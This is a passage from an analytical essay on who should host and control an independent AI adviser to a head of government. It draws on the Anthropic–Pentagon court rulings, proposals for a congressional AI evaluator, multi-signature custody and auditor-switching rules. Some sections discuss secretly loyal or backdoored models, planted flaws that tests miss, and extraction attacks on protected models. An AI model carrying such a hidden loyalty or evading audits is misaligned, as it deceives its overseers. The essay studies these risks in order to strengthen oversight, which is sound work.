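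The majority also had to decide whether an openly declared limit could be a supply chain risk. It read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On the wider policy question, the majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

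Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a certain manipulator as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

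Lin read her statute much as Henderson read the other one, holding that it covers covert acts and not a company's public position on contract terms. She also concluded that the department's stated reasons were a pretext. The department's records showed no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. In his memo, dated one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

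The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. "Any person" who might "manipulate" a product is much broader than an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, so a company could fall under one statute and not the other. Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. But the courts disagree about why the department acted and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin's account of the motive is supported by more detail, particularly Michael's email. It is hard to see why Michael would be close to a deal with a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat to national security.

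Under the majority's definition, a private custodian that refused to add the instruction "leave out speculative risks" to an adviser in the department's systems might count as a supply chain risk, however good its reasons. A custodian's job is to control how the adviser operates and to decline some of the changes the principal asks for, which is close to what the majority took "manipulate" and "deny" to mean. No court has considered such a case, and a custodian that Congress had created by law would have a better defence.

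The argument from reliability applies less to an adviser's objections, because predicting that a strike will fail doesn't stop the strike. But a terminal that refuses to work when an attestation check fails would look to a commander like a system an outsider can switch off in the middle of a crisis, so an operation should never depend on an adviser of this kind to proceed.

### Who could change Claude once it was deployed

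Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could do neither, and the government did not dispute this. By the time of the summary judgment briefs, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The department used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which it accessed through other companies' platforms. Once it had handed over the model, Anthropic could not log in, change the model, shut it down or see what users asked. The model could not change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the department tested before the department approved it. The testers gave the replacement prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people, rather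 like a divergence audit run by the customer.

| Action | Anthropic | The department and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new version of Claude | Yes | Relied on Anthropic |
| Put a new version into service | No | Yes, after testing |
| Alter or shut down the deployed model | No | Could withdraw it at any time |
| See what users asked | No | Yes, since they ran the systems |
| Enforce the limits on use | Only through the contract | Could break them without Anthropic's seeing it |

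Anthropic's two limits were therefore only promises in a contract. Claude Gov included a program that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

An outside custodian would have just as little visibility if the principal's office ran the adviser on its own infrastructure. The head of government's aides could edit the system prompt, and a custodian that had only supplied the model might be unable to see or prevent the edit. A contract clause forbidding such edits would have the same weakness as Anthropic's usage policy, because only the aides could check whether they were complying.

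Regular remote attestation from the office's servers would reveal an edit but not prevent it. If the reports stopped, the custodian would at least know that something had changed. But the reports would have to leave what may be a classified network by a route that the office controls.

To prevent edits, the custodian needs physical or cryptographic control of the adviser. It could own the machines, or encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server whose measurement matches the published one. Either arrangement would let the custodian stop the adviser from starting, which is roughly the power that Michael's memo wrongly attributed to Anthropic. The department reacted fiercely when it merely suspected that a supplier had this power. A principal would have to accept it in advance, knowing that losing the adviser would mean losing only its advice.

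Anthropic's influence continued after delivery only through training. The D.C. Circuit described how the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles, and a model keeps what it learns this way when it runs on the customer's machines. An adviser trained to raise objections would likewise keep that tendency on its principal's server, but this offers limited protection, because the model in *ATI*'s trials usually followed a tampered system prompt.

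After the government dropped its claim about real-time access, it argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version during training. Katsas thought the current version's safety made little difference, because "AI three months from now will be totally different". Lin replied that the department tests every version and decides whether to use it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

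Research on hidden objectives supports the government's position here more strongly than its own lawyers' arguments did. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both found that planted flaws were hard to detect, so the department's tests could well miss a carefully hidden one. But this argument applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling it out.

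Distrust of a supplier is a sensible reason to buy from someone else, and also to want the adviser's weights tested by a body that neither the supplier nor the principal controls. The department feared hidden changes by the supplier, while the strike example concerns hidden changes by the customer. A custodian could look for both, but flaws that came from training would be as hard for it to find as for anyone else.

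### The replacement supplier and its terms

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Lin's order names no other replacement for the military work. Three days earlier, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

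A replacement probably had to accept the "any lawful use" clause, because Hegseth's January memo required it in every AI contract. The memo does not set out the terms of OpenAI's contract, however, and some technical limits may have survived there. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the news site The Information published. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his judgement of its terms deserves some caution.

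The new supplier also hadn't necessarily taken over Claude's work when it was announced. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. Civilian agencies were affected too. One company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

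Replacing an AI adviser would be much easier than replacing Claude was for the Pentagon. The department had classified systems and had built Claude into software that many people used every day, yet it found a willing replacement within hours. A leader who wants a second opinion can open another chatbot on her phone, as Trump reportedly did with Grok before the capture of President Maduro. She could presumably find a more agreeable adviser within minutes.

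### Switching a supplier and punishing one

Nobody in either case argued that the department had to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March injunction expressly allowed it to move to other providers by lawful means. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

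Lin's judgment protects a supplier from retaliation, but it doesn't stop a principal from quietly letting a contract expire, so it offers a custodian little reassurance on this point. The custodian could keep perfect control over the adviser's configuration while nobody consulted the adviser. Some professions have rules that require a client to explain or report a change of adviser. Without a similar rule, the principal's easiest response to an objection is to drop the adviser.

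The law remains unsettled on whether the government may also punish a supplier. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his order against all commercial activity. Its lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the order by the time of Lin's judgment, and companies reading it in March had good reason to take it literally.

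A campaign like this one threatens a custodian's business with its other clients as well as the contract in dispute, and warns every other supplier what might follow a refusal. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of leading AI companies told Lin's court that the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A custodian with other government business could respond to such a threat by making its adviser milder before anyone asked. Neither attestation nor a divergence audit would detect this, because the approved version itself would be milder. The court record doesn't show that any supplier has done this.

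In April, while the government was still defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it. Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had a model that the government wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A custodian whose adviser was no better than rival advisers would lack that advantage and depend much more on whatever legal protection its founders had given it.

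## Who should be the custodian: an office under Congress, an arbitration body and other candidates

The people who set up a custodian, fund it and appoint its head will all be able to influence it, so choosing a custodian partly means choosing whose influence to accept. Nobody in the United States yet hosts an independent AI adviser for a leader. But a think tank has proposed an office under Congress to test the government's AI, and an arbitration body already runs an AI system for opposing parties who don't trust each other.

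### An evaluator that answers to Congress

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, is about models with a hidden objective of serving one person or organisation. Unlike a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, a secretly loyal model serves that objective whenever it gets the chance. It might, for example, overlook intelligence that incriminates the person it serves.

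The essay's main argument is that the executive branch has every incentive to look for a model loyal to a foreign state or to the model's developer, because such a model would be working against the branch. It has no similar incentive to look for a model loyal to the executive branch itself. Yet every institution now placed to evaluate frontier models belongs to that branch, which classifies the results.

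The executive branch also has great power over the developers. It buys their products, licenses the export of the chips they train on, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. A company that depends on the government this much may adjust its models to please officials before anyone asks. The essay's example of open pressure is the Biden White House's campaign to make social media platforms remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the campaign was unconstitutional.

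This argument rests on incentives, and the essay gives no example of a government planting a loyalty in a model. The retaliation against Anthropic is better evidence of how hard an administration can press an AI company than the pandemic posts are, although the Anthropic dispute was about permitted uses.

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models used in government and the commercial versions that most offices run. Its staff would try to provoke each model into putting an official's interests above the law, then report to Congress and publish what they could. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress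 on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

Independent researchers could start auditing the commercial models now, because congressional staff use the same ones as the public. If audits became routine, a later decision to shut the auditors out would attract attention. The foundation also expects some companies to welcome audits, because a company under pressure to insert a backdoor could truthfully reply that auditors would find it. That is too optimistic at present, because searches for hidden objectives often fail. Still, even a one-in-three chance of exposure might make an official hesitate to ask for a backdoor.

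The proposal covers evaluation but not hosting, so the evaluator would not run an adviser, hold its keys or approve changes to its prompt. The evaluator might discover that an approved model secretly favoured the head of government. But if her aides rewrote the system prompt on the morning of the strike decision, the evaluator's last report would describe a configuration that was no longer running.

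The essay also warns that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets the government check a model also lets it shape the model. The warning applies to Congress too, since a majority party could press the evaluator to call a model disloyal for accepting the president's reading of a disputed statute. Loyalty to the law is hard to test when the president and Congress disagree about what the law is, as they often do about the use of force.

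### Could Congress's office be the host as well?

GAO is well protected from presidents. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a listed cause such as neglect of duty.

That protection creates a constitutional problem for hosting. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General decide which spending cuts the president had to make. It held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An adviser's host doesn't make such decisions, but controlling a system inside the White House looks more like executive work than an audit does. No court has ruled on the question, and a president who objected to the arrangement would have a respectable argument.

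Access to records is a second problem. GAO can normally sue an agency that withholds them, but not when the president has designated the activities concerned as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Much of the material for a decision about a strike would fall under that exception. GAO is protected from the president but not from Congress, which closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding.

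Congress's current proposals would instead put AI oversight in the executive branch. The three main bills on frontier AI would all place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. None of the three is law. An earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal assigned oversight to the Department of Energy, also in the executive branch, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

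These regulators would mainly protect the public from dangerous models. An executive agency suits that work, but it would be a poor choice as custodian of a president's adviser. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July 2026 text of the Act, which its sponsor has since revised, would have let the Commerce Secretary alone choose the regulator's head, without Senate confirmation. A custodian appointed that way would owe the job to a member of the president's cabinet.

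Private evaluators would not necessarily remove the conflict of interest either. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors will be outside the government, but they will work for companies that are hiring them to meet a White House deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would rely on private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. That is plausible if the worry is the labs' influence, but an assessor inside the executive branch is less independent when the adviser's principal is the president. The institute also warns that a requirement for government approval is only as strong as the approving agency's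 staff and tools. A custodian that couldn't keep up with new models would end up signing whatever the supplier sent.

### The arbitration association's AI arbitrator

Private arbitration has long had to find a neutral person whom both sides will accept. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit founded in 1926, has administered more than eight million cases. It opened an AI arbitrator to the public on 3 November 2025, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

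The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator takes low-value, two-party construction disputes that involve only claims for money and need no live witnesses. Binding awards are not available in California. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure.

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence. If either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.
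2. The system summarises each party's submissions, and the party checks the summary.
3. The system weighs the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where needed, signs it and issues it.

The parties control what they submit and can correct the system's account of it, but they never see the draft award. Only arbitrators can open the screens for editing and regenerating parts of the analysis, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026. A party can't delete its own position statement while the system is analysing it. The association controls the model, the prompts and the legal materials the system may use. In the strike example, the aides could still choose which documents to send, but they would lose access to the prompt and the draft advice.

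Both parties have to trust the American Arbitration Association on everything they can't see. In the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, chief information officer Diana Didia describes carefully engineered prompts, continuous performance scoring and the need to retest the system whenever the underlying model changes. She adds that many organisations don't know which models their tools are running on. The association's public materials cover the tool's scope, training data, ethics and privacy, according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025). Those materials are useful, but a party would need a published configuration and an attestation to confirm that its opponent's case went to the same system.

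The human review is also hard to assess. Travers Smith, another law firm, says parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. If arbitrators almost never changed a draft, the AI would in practice be deciding the cases. A Canadian court has set aside an award because an arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented citation. A custodian could address this problem for an adviser by keeping every draft and publishing how often its staff changed one.

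An honest custodian can also mislead people by accident. In its July release notes, the association reported fixing a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the sums awarded before finishing a required review of the key issues. It also listed a known fault, not yet fixed, that could make a case page wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. Because of a similar error, the head of government might read in a briefing that no damage assessment had arrived when one had. The association deserves credit for publishing these faults, and a custodian should publish its own.

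Figures on the system's benefits are still projections. The association reports cases finishing 20% to 25% faster in early testing, while Akin gives its forecast as 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of about 45% at the midpoints. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. An adviser that a leader may decline to use could also go unused.

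The bigger difference from the strike example is that arbitration has two sides. If the association secretly favoured the builder, the homeowner would have a reason to complain, and each party's lawyer reads the other's submissions. A head of government consulting her adviser has no opposing party, so her position is closer to that of someone using the association's Resolution Simulator, a separate tool that takes one party's account of a dispute and returns a non-binding decision. A user who dislikes the result can presumably rewrite the account and try again.

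A neutral body can favour the customers who bring it work, even when it hears disputes between two sides. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that lawyers for workers already regard employment arbitration as tilted towards employers. An employer may bring many cases, while most workers have only one. If a custodian depended on fees from the head of government's office, its only customer would be the person it was supposed to be independent of.

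### A model as the neutral party

Some computer scientists hope to rely less on a neutral organisation by giving part of its role to a model. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their simplest example is an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on four things:

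- a model
- a prompt, which asks whether A is bigger than B
- limits on the input, so that each may enter only a number
- limits on the output, so that the model may answer only "first" or "second"

Each then enters a figure privately, and both receive the one-word answer. Cryptographers can already solve this problem with mathematics alone. A model becomes useful when the private material is a set of documents and the question needs judgement. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator and a company agree on a model that reads the company's code and databases and reports only whether the company stores customers' data dangerously, so the regulator learns no trade secrets.

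The same method could let a legislature oversee the strike adviser without reading the war plan. The head of government's office and a legislative committee would agree on a model and on one question, such as "Did the adviser object to the plan?" The model would read the complete record of the consultation, and the committee would receive only a one-word answer, which it could use to decide whether to demand more information.

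Shumailov and colleagues list three conditions for trusting such a system. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. The parties must be able to verify which model, prompt and limits are in force and where information can flow. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough for the task.

If an adviser kept no memory between conversations, a leader could not gradually teach it to flatter her, but it would also have no record of its earlier warnings. Someone would have to supply its past advice each time, and if her aides did this, they could omit the embarrassing parts. The custodian should therefore keep the record of past advice and attach it to each new conversation.

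The environment still needs a host, and the paper says there is no standard for who that should be. It suggests a neutral party that all participants trust to act fairly, with written agreements on data handling, access and how to settle disputes. The host has to secure the machines, provide attestation, clear the model's memory after each use, deal with faults and submit to audits. The parties might also let the host decide which questions the model will answer. These duties are much of a custodian's job. With the model, the parties don't have to trust the host as much to keep secrets, but they still depend on the host to keep the service running and follow the agreed rules.

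Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than mathematical proofs, because ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that the model answered the question correctly. In their test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when checking solutions to a map-colouring problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones, but there is still no way to prove that their answers are correct.

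*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports a working version on attested hardware. Three small models answered questions about a document that contained sensitive details. When an attacker designed the questions to extract those details, the unprotected models revealed some of them in 59% to 100% of their answers. Extra training and a second model that checked every answer reduced this to 1% to 3%. The check took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting an answer that failed it took another 29.4 seconds. The protection also lowered the models' scores on general questions by up to 5.3 percentage points.

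A program that rewrites an adviser's answers to remove secrets without changing the meaning of the answers could, if its instructions were slightly different, remove objections. The custodian would therefore have to publish and attest the program's configuration along with the rest of the adviser's configuration.

### Six candidates compared

The table compares six possible hosts on the same tests, with the president of the United States as the principal. The entries are judgements about typical bodies, and a well-written law could improve several of them.

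| Candidate | Independence from the president | Technical skill | Security clearance | Funding | Who can remove its head | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak if the government is a large customer | Highest | Available, but the executive grants it | Sales, including to the government | Its board | Contract claims, and whatever new law adds |
| An executive agency | Weakest | Fair, if it can compete for staff | Easy | Congress, usually at the president's request | The president, in most cases | Largely immune from suit |
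| A legislative auditor such as GAO | Strong, but dependent on Congress | Strong in auditing, untested in hosting AI | Staff can hold it, with limits on access to intelligence | Congress, every year | Congress, for listed causes | Largely immune |
| A court-supervised body | Strong | Low unless the court hires experts | Feasible | The courts' budget or a special fund | The supervising court | Usually immune when obeying the court |
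| A private trust | Strong if it has an endowment | Depends on whom it hires | The executive can refuse or revoke it | Endowment, gifts or fees | Other trustees, or a court for misconduct | Trustees answer for breaches of duty |
| An international body | Strong against one leader, weak against powerful members | Can recruit widely | Very unlikely for war plans | Member states | Member states | Usually immune under treaty |

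A trust with a large endowment and trustees whom no politician can dismiss could still lose its role overnight if the executive withdrew its staff's security clearances. US courts rarely overrule such decisions, following the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A law creating a custodian would therefore have to specify who grants its clearances and on what grounds they can be revoked, because otherwise the president could dismiss it indirectly.

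A court can handle secrets, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does when it rules on classified requests for surveillance, usually after hearing only the government. But American courts settle disputes that someone brings to them, and they are badly suited to running a server or testing a new prompt at short notice. A court would do better hearing appeals when the custodian and the principal disagree about a change.

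Judges would also need to know what they may review. Bloomberg Government explains that under US arbitration law, they can overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but they generally can't examine the reasoning. A similar limit would suit court review of a custodian. A judge could examine whether the custodian followed its procedure for changing the adviser, but not whether the strike was wise.

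The same distinction should probably apply to liability. If a custodian had to pay damages whenever advice turned out badly, it would configure the adviser to hedge everything, and the head of government would learn nothing from an objection. Akin notes that the association's rules exclude arbitrators' liability. Without that exclusion, nearly every losing party would sue them. A custodian should get similar protection for the content of the advice but none for secret changes, leaks or false attestations.

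An international body seems the least suitable custodian. No government would send its war plans to an organisation whose staff answer to other governments. Such a body might be a better custodian for an adviser that several countries share, for example one advising on a pandemic, since none of them would want another to control the adviser's settings.

The developer knows the model best, but it is also the candidate most exposed to commercial pressure and would be judging its own product. Any other custodian will still depend on the developer for new versions and help with faults, so excluding it entirely isn't realistic.

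On this comparison, splitting the custodian's work looks better than giving it all to one body. A cleared operator inside the executive branch could run the machines, which would avoid much of the constitutional difficulty with GAO. An evaluator under Congress could test the approved model. Neither could change the configuration alone, because that power would belong to a group.

### Requiring several signatures

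Under shared custody, several bodies each hold a signing key, and a change takes effect only when enough of them have signed it. The head of government's terminal would enforce this by rejecting any new configuration with fewer than, say, three valid signatures out of five. ICANN already uses a version of this for the master key that protects the internet's system of names. It can use the master key only when at least three of seven volunteers, each of whom holds a physical key to a safe-deposit box, are on site.

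Suppose that each of $n$ custodians is captured with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that a change needs $k$ signatures. The probability that captured custodians can push a change through by themselves is

$$P=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If five custodians each have an independent 20% chance of being captured and three signatures are required, the chances that exactly three, four or five are captured are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%. The chance that at least three are captured is therefore 5.8%, compared with a 20% chance of capture for a single custodian.

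Requiring more signatures makes bad changes harder, but it also makes good changes easier to block.

| Signatures required out of five | Chance that captured members can force a change | Chance that captured members can block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Requiring four signatures to change an adviser's configuration looks better than requiring three. If a change is blocked, the approved version keeps running and aides can still attach factual corrections to their questions, whereas a forced change could silence the adviser. Security repairs are an exception and might need a separate rule, because a delay could leave the system open to attack.

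These figures depend heavily on the custodians being captured independently of one another. If one campaign of pressure captures either all five or none, the chance of a forced change is 20% again, whatever the threshold. If each custodian's total chance of capture stays at 20% but half of it comes from a campaign that captures all five at once, the chance that three or more are captured rises from 5.8% to about 11%. And if each custodian is more likely than not to be captured, a majority rule is riskier than a single custodian. At a 60% chance each, three or more of the five are captured 68% of the time.

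Five custodians who all depend on the same budget are not much safer than one. The keys should go to bodies that different people appoint and fund, such as a committee seat reserved for the opposition, a court-appointed expert and a technical trust. This is easier under divided government. When one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, several keys may come under the same influence after a single election.

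The principal's office should probably hold one key as well. With four signatures required, it could not change the adviser alone or veto a change that everyone else supported, but it would see every proposal and could object. A stricter rule could require the principal's signature, along with others, for any change. She could then be sure that nobody had altered her adviser without her knowledge, but she could also refuse to replace an adviser that had come to favour her.

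A group can share a decryption key as well as the power to sign. In Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, the secret is a number $s$ hidden in a curve,

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2,$$

with $a_1$ and $a_2$ chosen at random. Each custodian receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and so reveal $s=f(0)$, while two points fit some curve for every possible value of $s$ and so reveal nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact.) The custodians could protect the adviser's weights or its stored conversations this way. Whoever puts the three points together then holds the whole secret, so that step should take place inside a TEE.

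### The custodian's own power

A custodian strong enough to resist a head of government raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Voters elected her and can remove her, but the custodian's unelected staff would shape what she reads before she decides on war.

The custodian would have more influence than its formal authority suggests. Its defenders usually reply, correctly, that the adviser has no veto. The head of government can ignore it, and a legislature can change the custodian's mandate or abolish the custodian by law. Elected leaders already accept auditors and statisticians whose figures they cannot edit. But the Foundation for American Innovation argues that small biases in AI matter because a model's output determines which option comes first and which facts a policymaker sees. If so, the same applies to a custodian's biases as to a developer's. Some leaders would also avoid a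 sound but risky operation if the adviser's objection were recorded, because a committee might later ask why they overruled it.

The custodian's mandate can limit this influence. It could allow the custodian to run the adviser only on questions that the principal's office sends, and bar it from giving advice of its own. A fixed delay before outsiders may read the advice would let the principal act without an immediate public fight. The legislature could also require a vote to renew the custodian every ten years, which is longer than most leaders serve. The custodian would then have to justify itself regularly, but would not face a threat after each unwelcome answer.

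The custodian might also read secrets. A TEE does not by itself protect the stored conversations, so the custodians should encrypt them under a key that no single body holds. A committee investigating the strike would then need several custodians to agree before it could open the conversations, and the system could log each time they were opened. Some risk would remain, because inspectors need realistic cases to test the adviser and may see classified material as a result.

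Bias is harder to prevent, since the custodian could choose a slanted configuration at the outset and then keep it unchanged. The first version should therefore need the same signatures as any later change, and an evaluator that neither hosts the adviser nor holds a key should test it before anyone signs. This separation also reduces the risk that the evaluator will shape the model it is checking. Signers with different politics are at least likely to argue about the prompt before they approve it.

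Finally, the custodian could switch the adviser off, perhaps the night before a decision. Requiring four signatures for a shutdown would prevent that, but a compromised server would keep giving advice until all four had signed. Instead, the rules could let any one custodian pause the service for an hour, require four to extend the pause, and log which body ordered it. Each custodian could be limited to one pause a month to prevent repeated short pauses. The operator could still cut the power, so a second site under a different operator should be ready to take over. The head of government would always be free to decide without the adviser, and would have to if both sites failed.

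## Auditors and government lawyers: what stops a client from seeking a more agreeable opinion

However well a custodian protects its adviser, the head of government's aides can put the same question to four other systems and pass on only the answer they like. How badly this misleads people depends on what they know about the other answers.

Suppose an adviser approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and a plan is as likely to be good as bad. An approval is four times as likely for a good plan, so it moves the odds that the plan is good from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose the aides consult five advisers of this quality, whose errors are independent, and report only that one approved. Someone who knows that they asked five has learned merely that the five did not all object. With $n$ advisers, the odds that the plan is good become

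$$\frac{1-0.2^n}{1-0.8^n}\ \text{to}\ 1,$$

which for five advisers is about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If the other four in fact objected, the odds are 1 to 64, because each objection divides them by four. The plan then has a 1.5% chance of being good, but anyone who takes the one approval at face value will put the chance at 80%.

| Advisers consulted | Chance that a bad plan gets at least one approval | Odds of a good plan if the aides report only that one approved | Odds if all the others objected |
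|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.7 to 1 | Even |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 64 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 65,536 |

Extra advisers are valuable when the aides report every answer. If each adviser is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent advisers is right 94% of the time. But extra opinions mislead the audience when somebody selects which ones it hears.

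AI systems learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, their majority would be right only 87% of the time. But a bad plan's chance of getting at least one approval would also fall, from 67% to 44%, because shopping for an approval works best when the advisers disagree a lot.

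### How US companies change auditors

A company pays an auditor for an opinion on its accounts, and investors rely on that opinion. The company's managers usually want a favourable opinion, and changing auditors to get one is called opinion shopping. US rules allow companies to change auditors but make the change conspicuous.

The *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), written by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how a public company must report a change of auditor. The company has four business days to report it under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the report must state whether the company dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports contained an unfavourable opinion.

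It must also describe any disagreement from the past two years that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if left unresolved, including those settled to the auditor's satisfaction. If settled disagreements were exempt, managers could give way to an auditor in March, replace it in April and report nothing. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law-firm checklist, adds that a company with no disagreements must say so plainly, and warns against vague phrases like "parted ways".

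The company then asks the former auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with this account. The company publishes the letter, so a dismissed auditor can contradict its former client in public. If the auditor refuses to write one, the company has to disclose the refusal.

Since 1988 a company has also had to disclose certain earlier conversations with its new auditor, including those about how to account for a particular transaction, what opinion the auditor might give, or the subject of a disagreement with the previous auditor. Many companies report that there were none. One company stated in a September 2008 announcement, reproduced on a blog of the legal education organisation PLI, that it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers on any such matter in the two previous years or since.

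This rule covers only the firm that gets the job. If managers sounded out five firms and hired the most accommodating, they would have to tell investors about their conversations with that firm but not with the other four. Under a professional standard from 1986, accountants who give this sort of opinion to another firm's client should consult the client's regular auditor, which narrows the gap a little.

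The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from managers. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, stock exchanges must refuse to list a company whose audit committee does not meet the Act's requirements. The committee consists of directors who are independent of management, and it is directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. A custodian's independence similarly depends on separating the person who receives the advice from the people who choose the adviser.

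### Whether opinion shopping works

Early US studies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one, found no general improvement and concluded that shopping for opinions was futile. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000), a study of UK companies, instead compared the opinion a company would get by switching auditors with the one it would get by staying. This is a better comparison because a company sliding towards bankruptcy may get a warning from its new auditor even though its old auditor might have been more likely to give one.

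Lennox's method first estimates both probabilities from the records of companies that switched and companies that stayed. Write $M_i=1$ if company $i$ receives a modified opinion, meaning one that contains a warning, usually about the company's survival. The expected benefit of switching is

$$\Delta_i=\Pr(M_i=1\mid\text{stay})-\Pr(M_i=1\mid\text{switch}).$$

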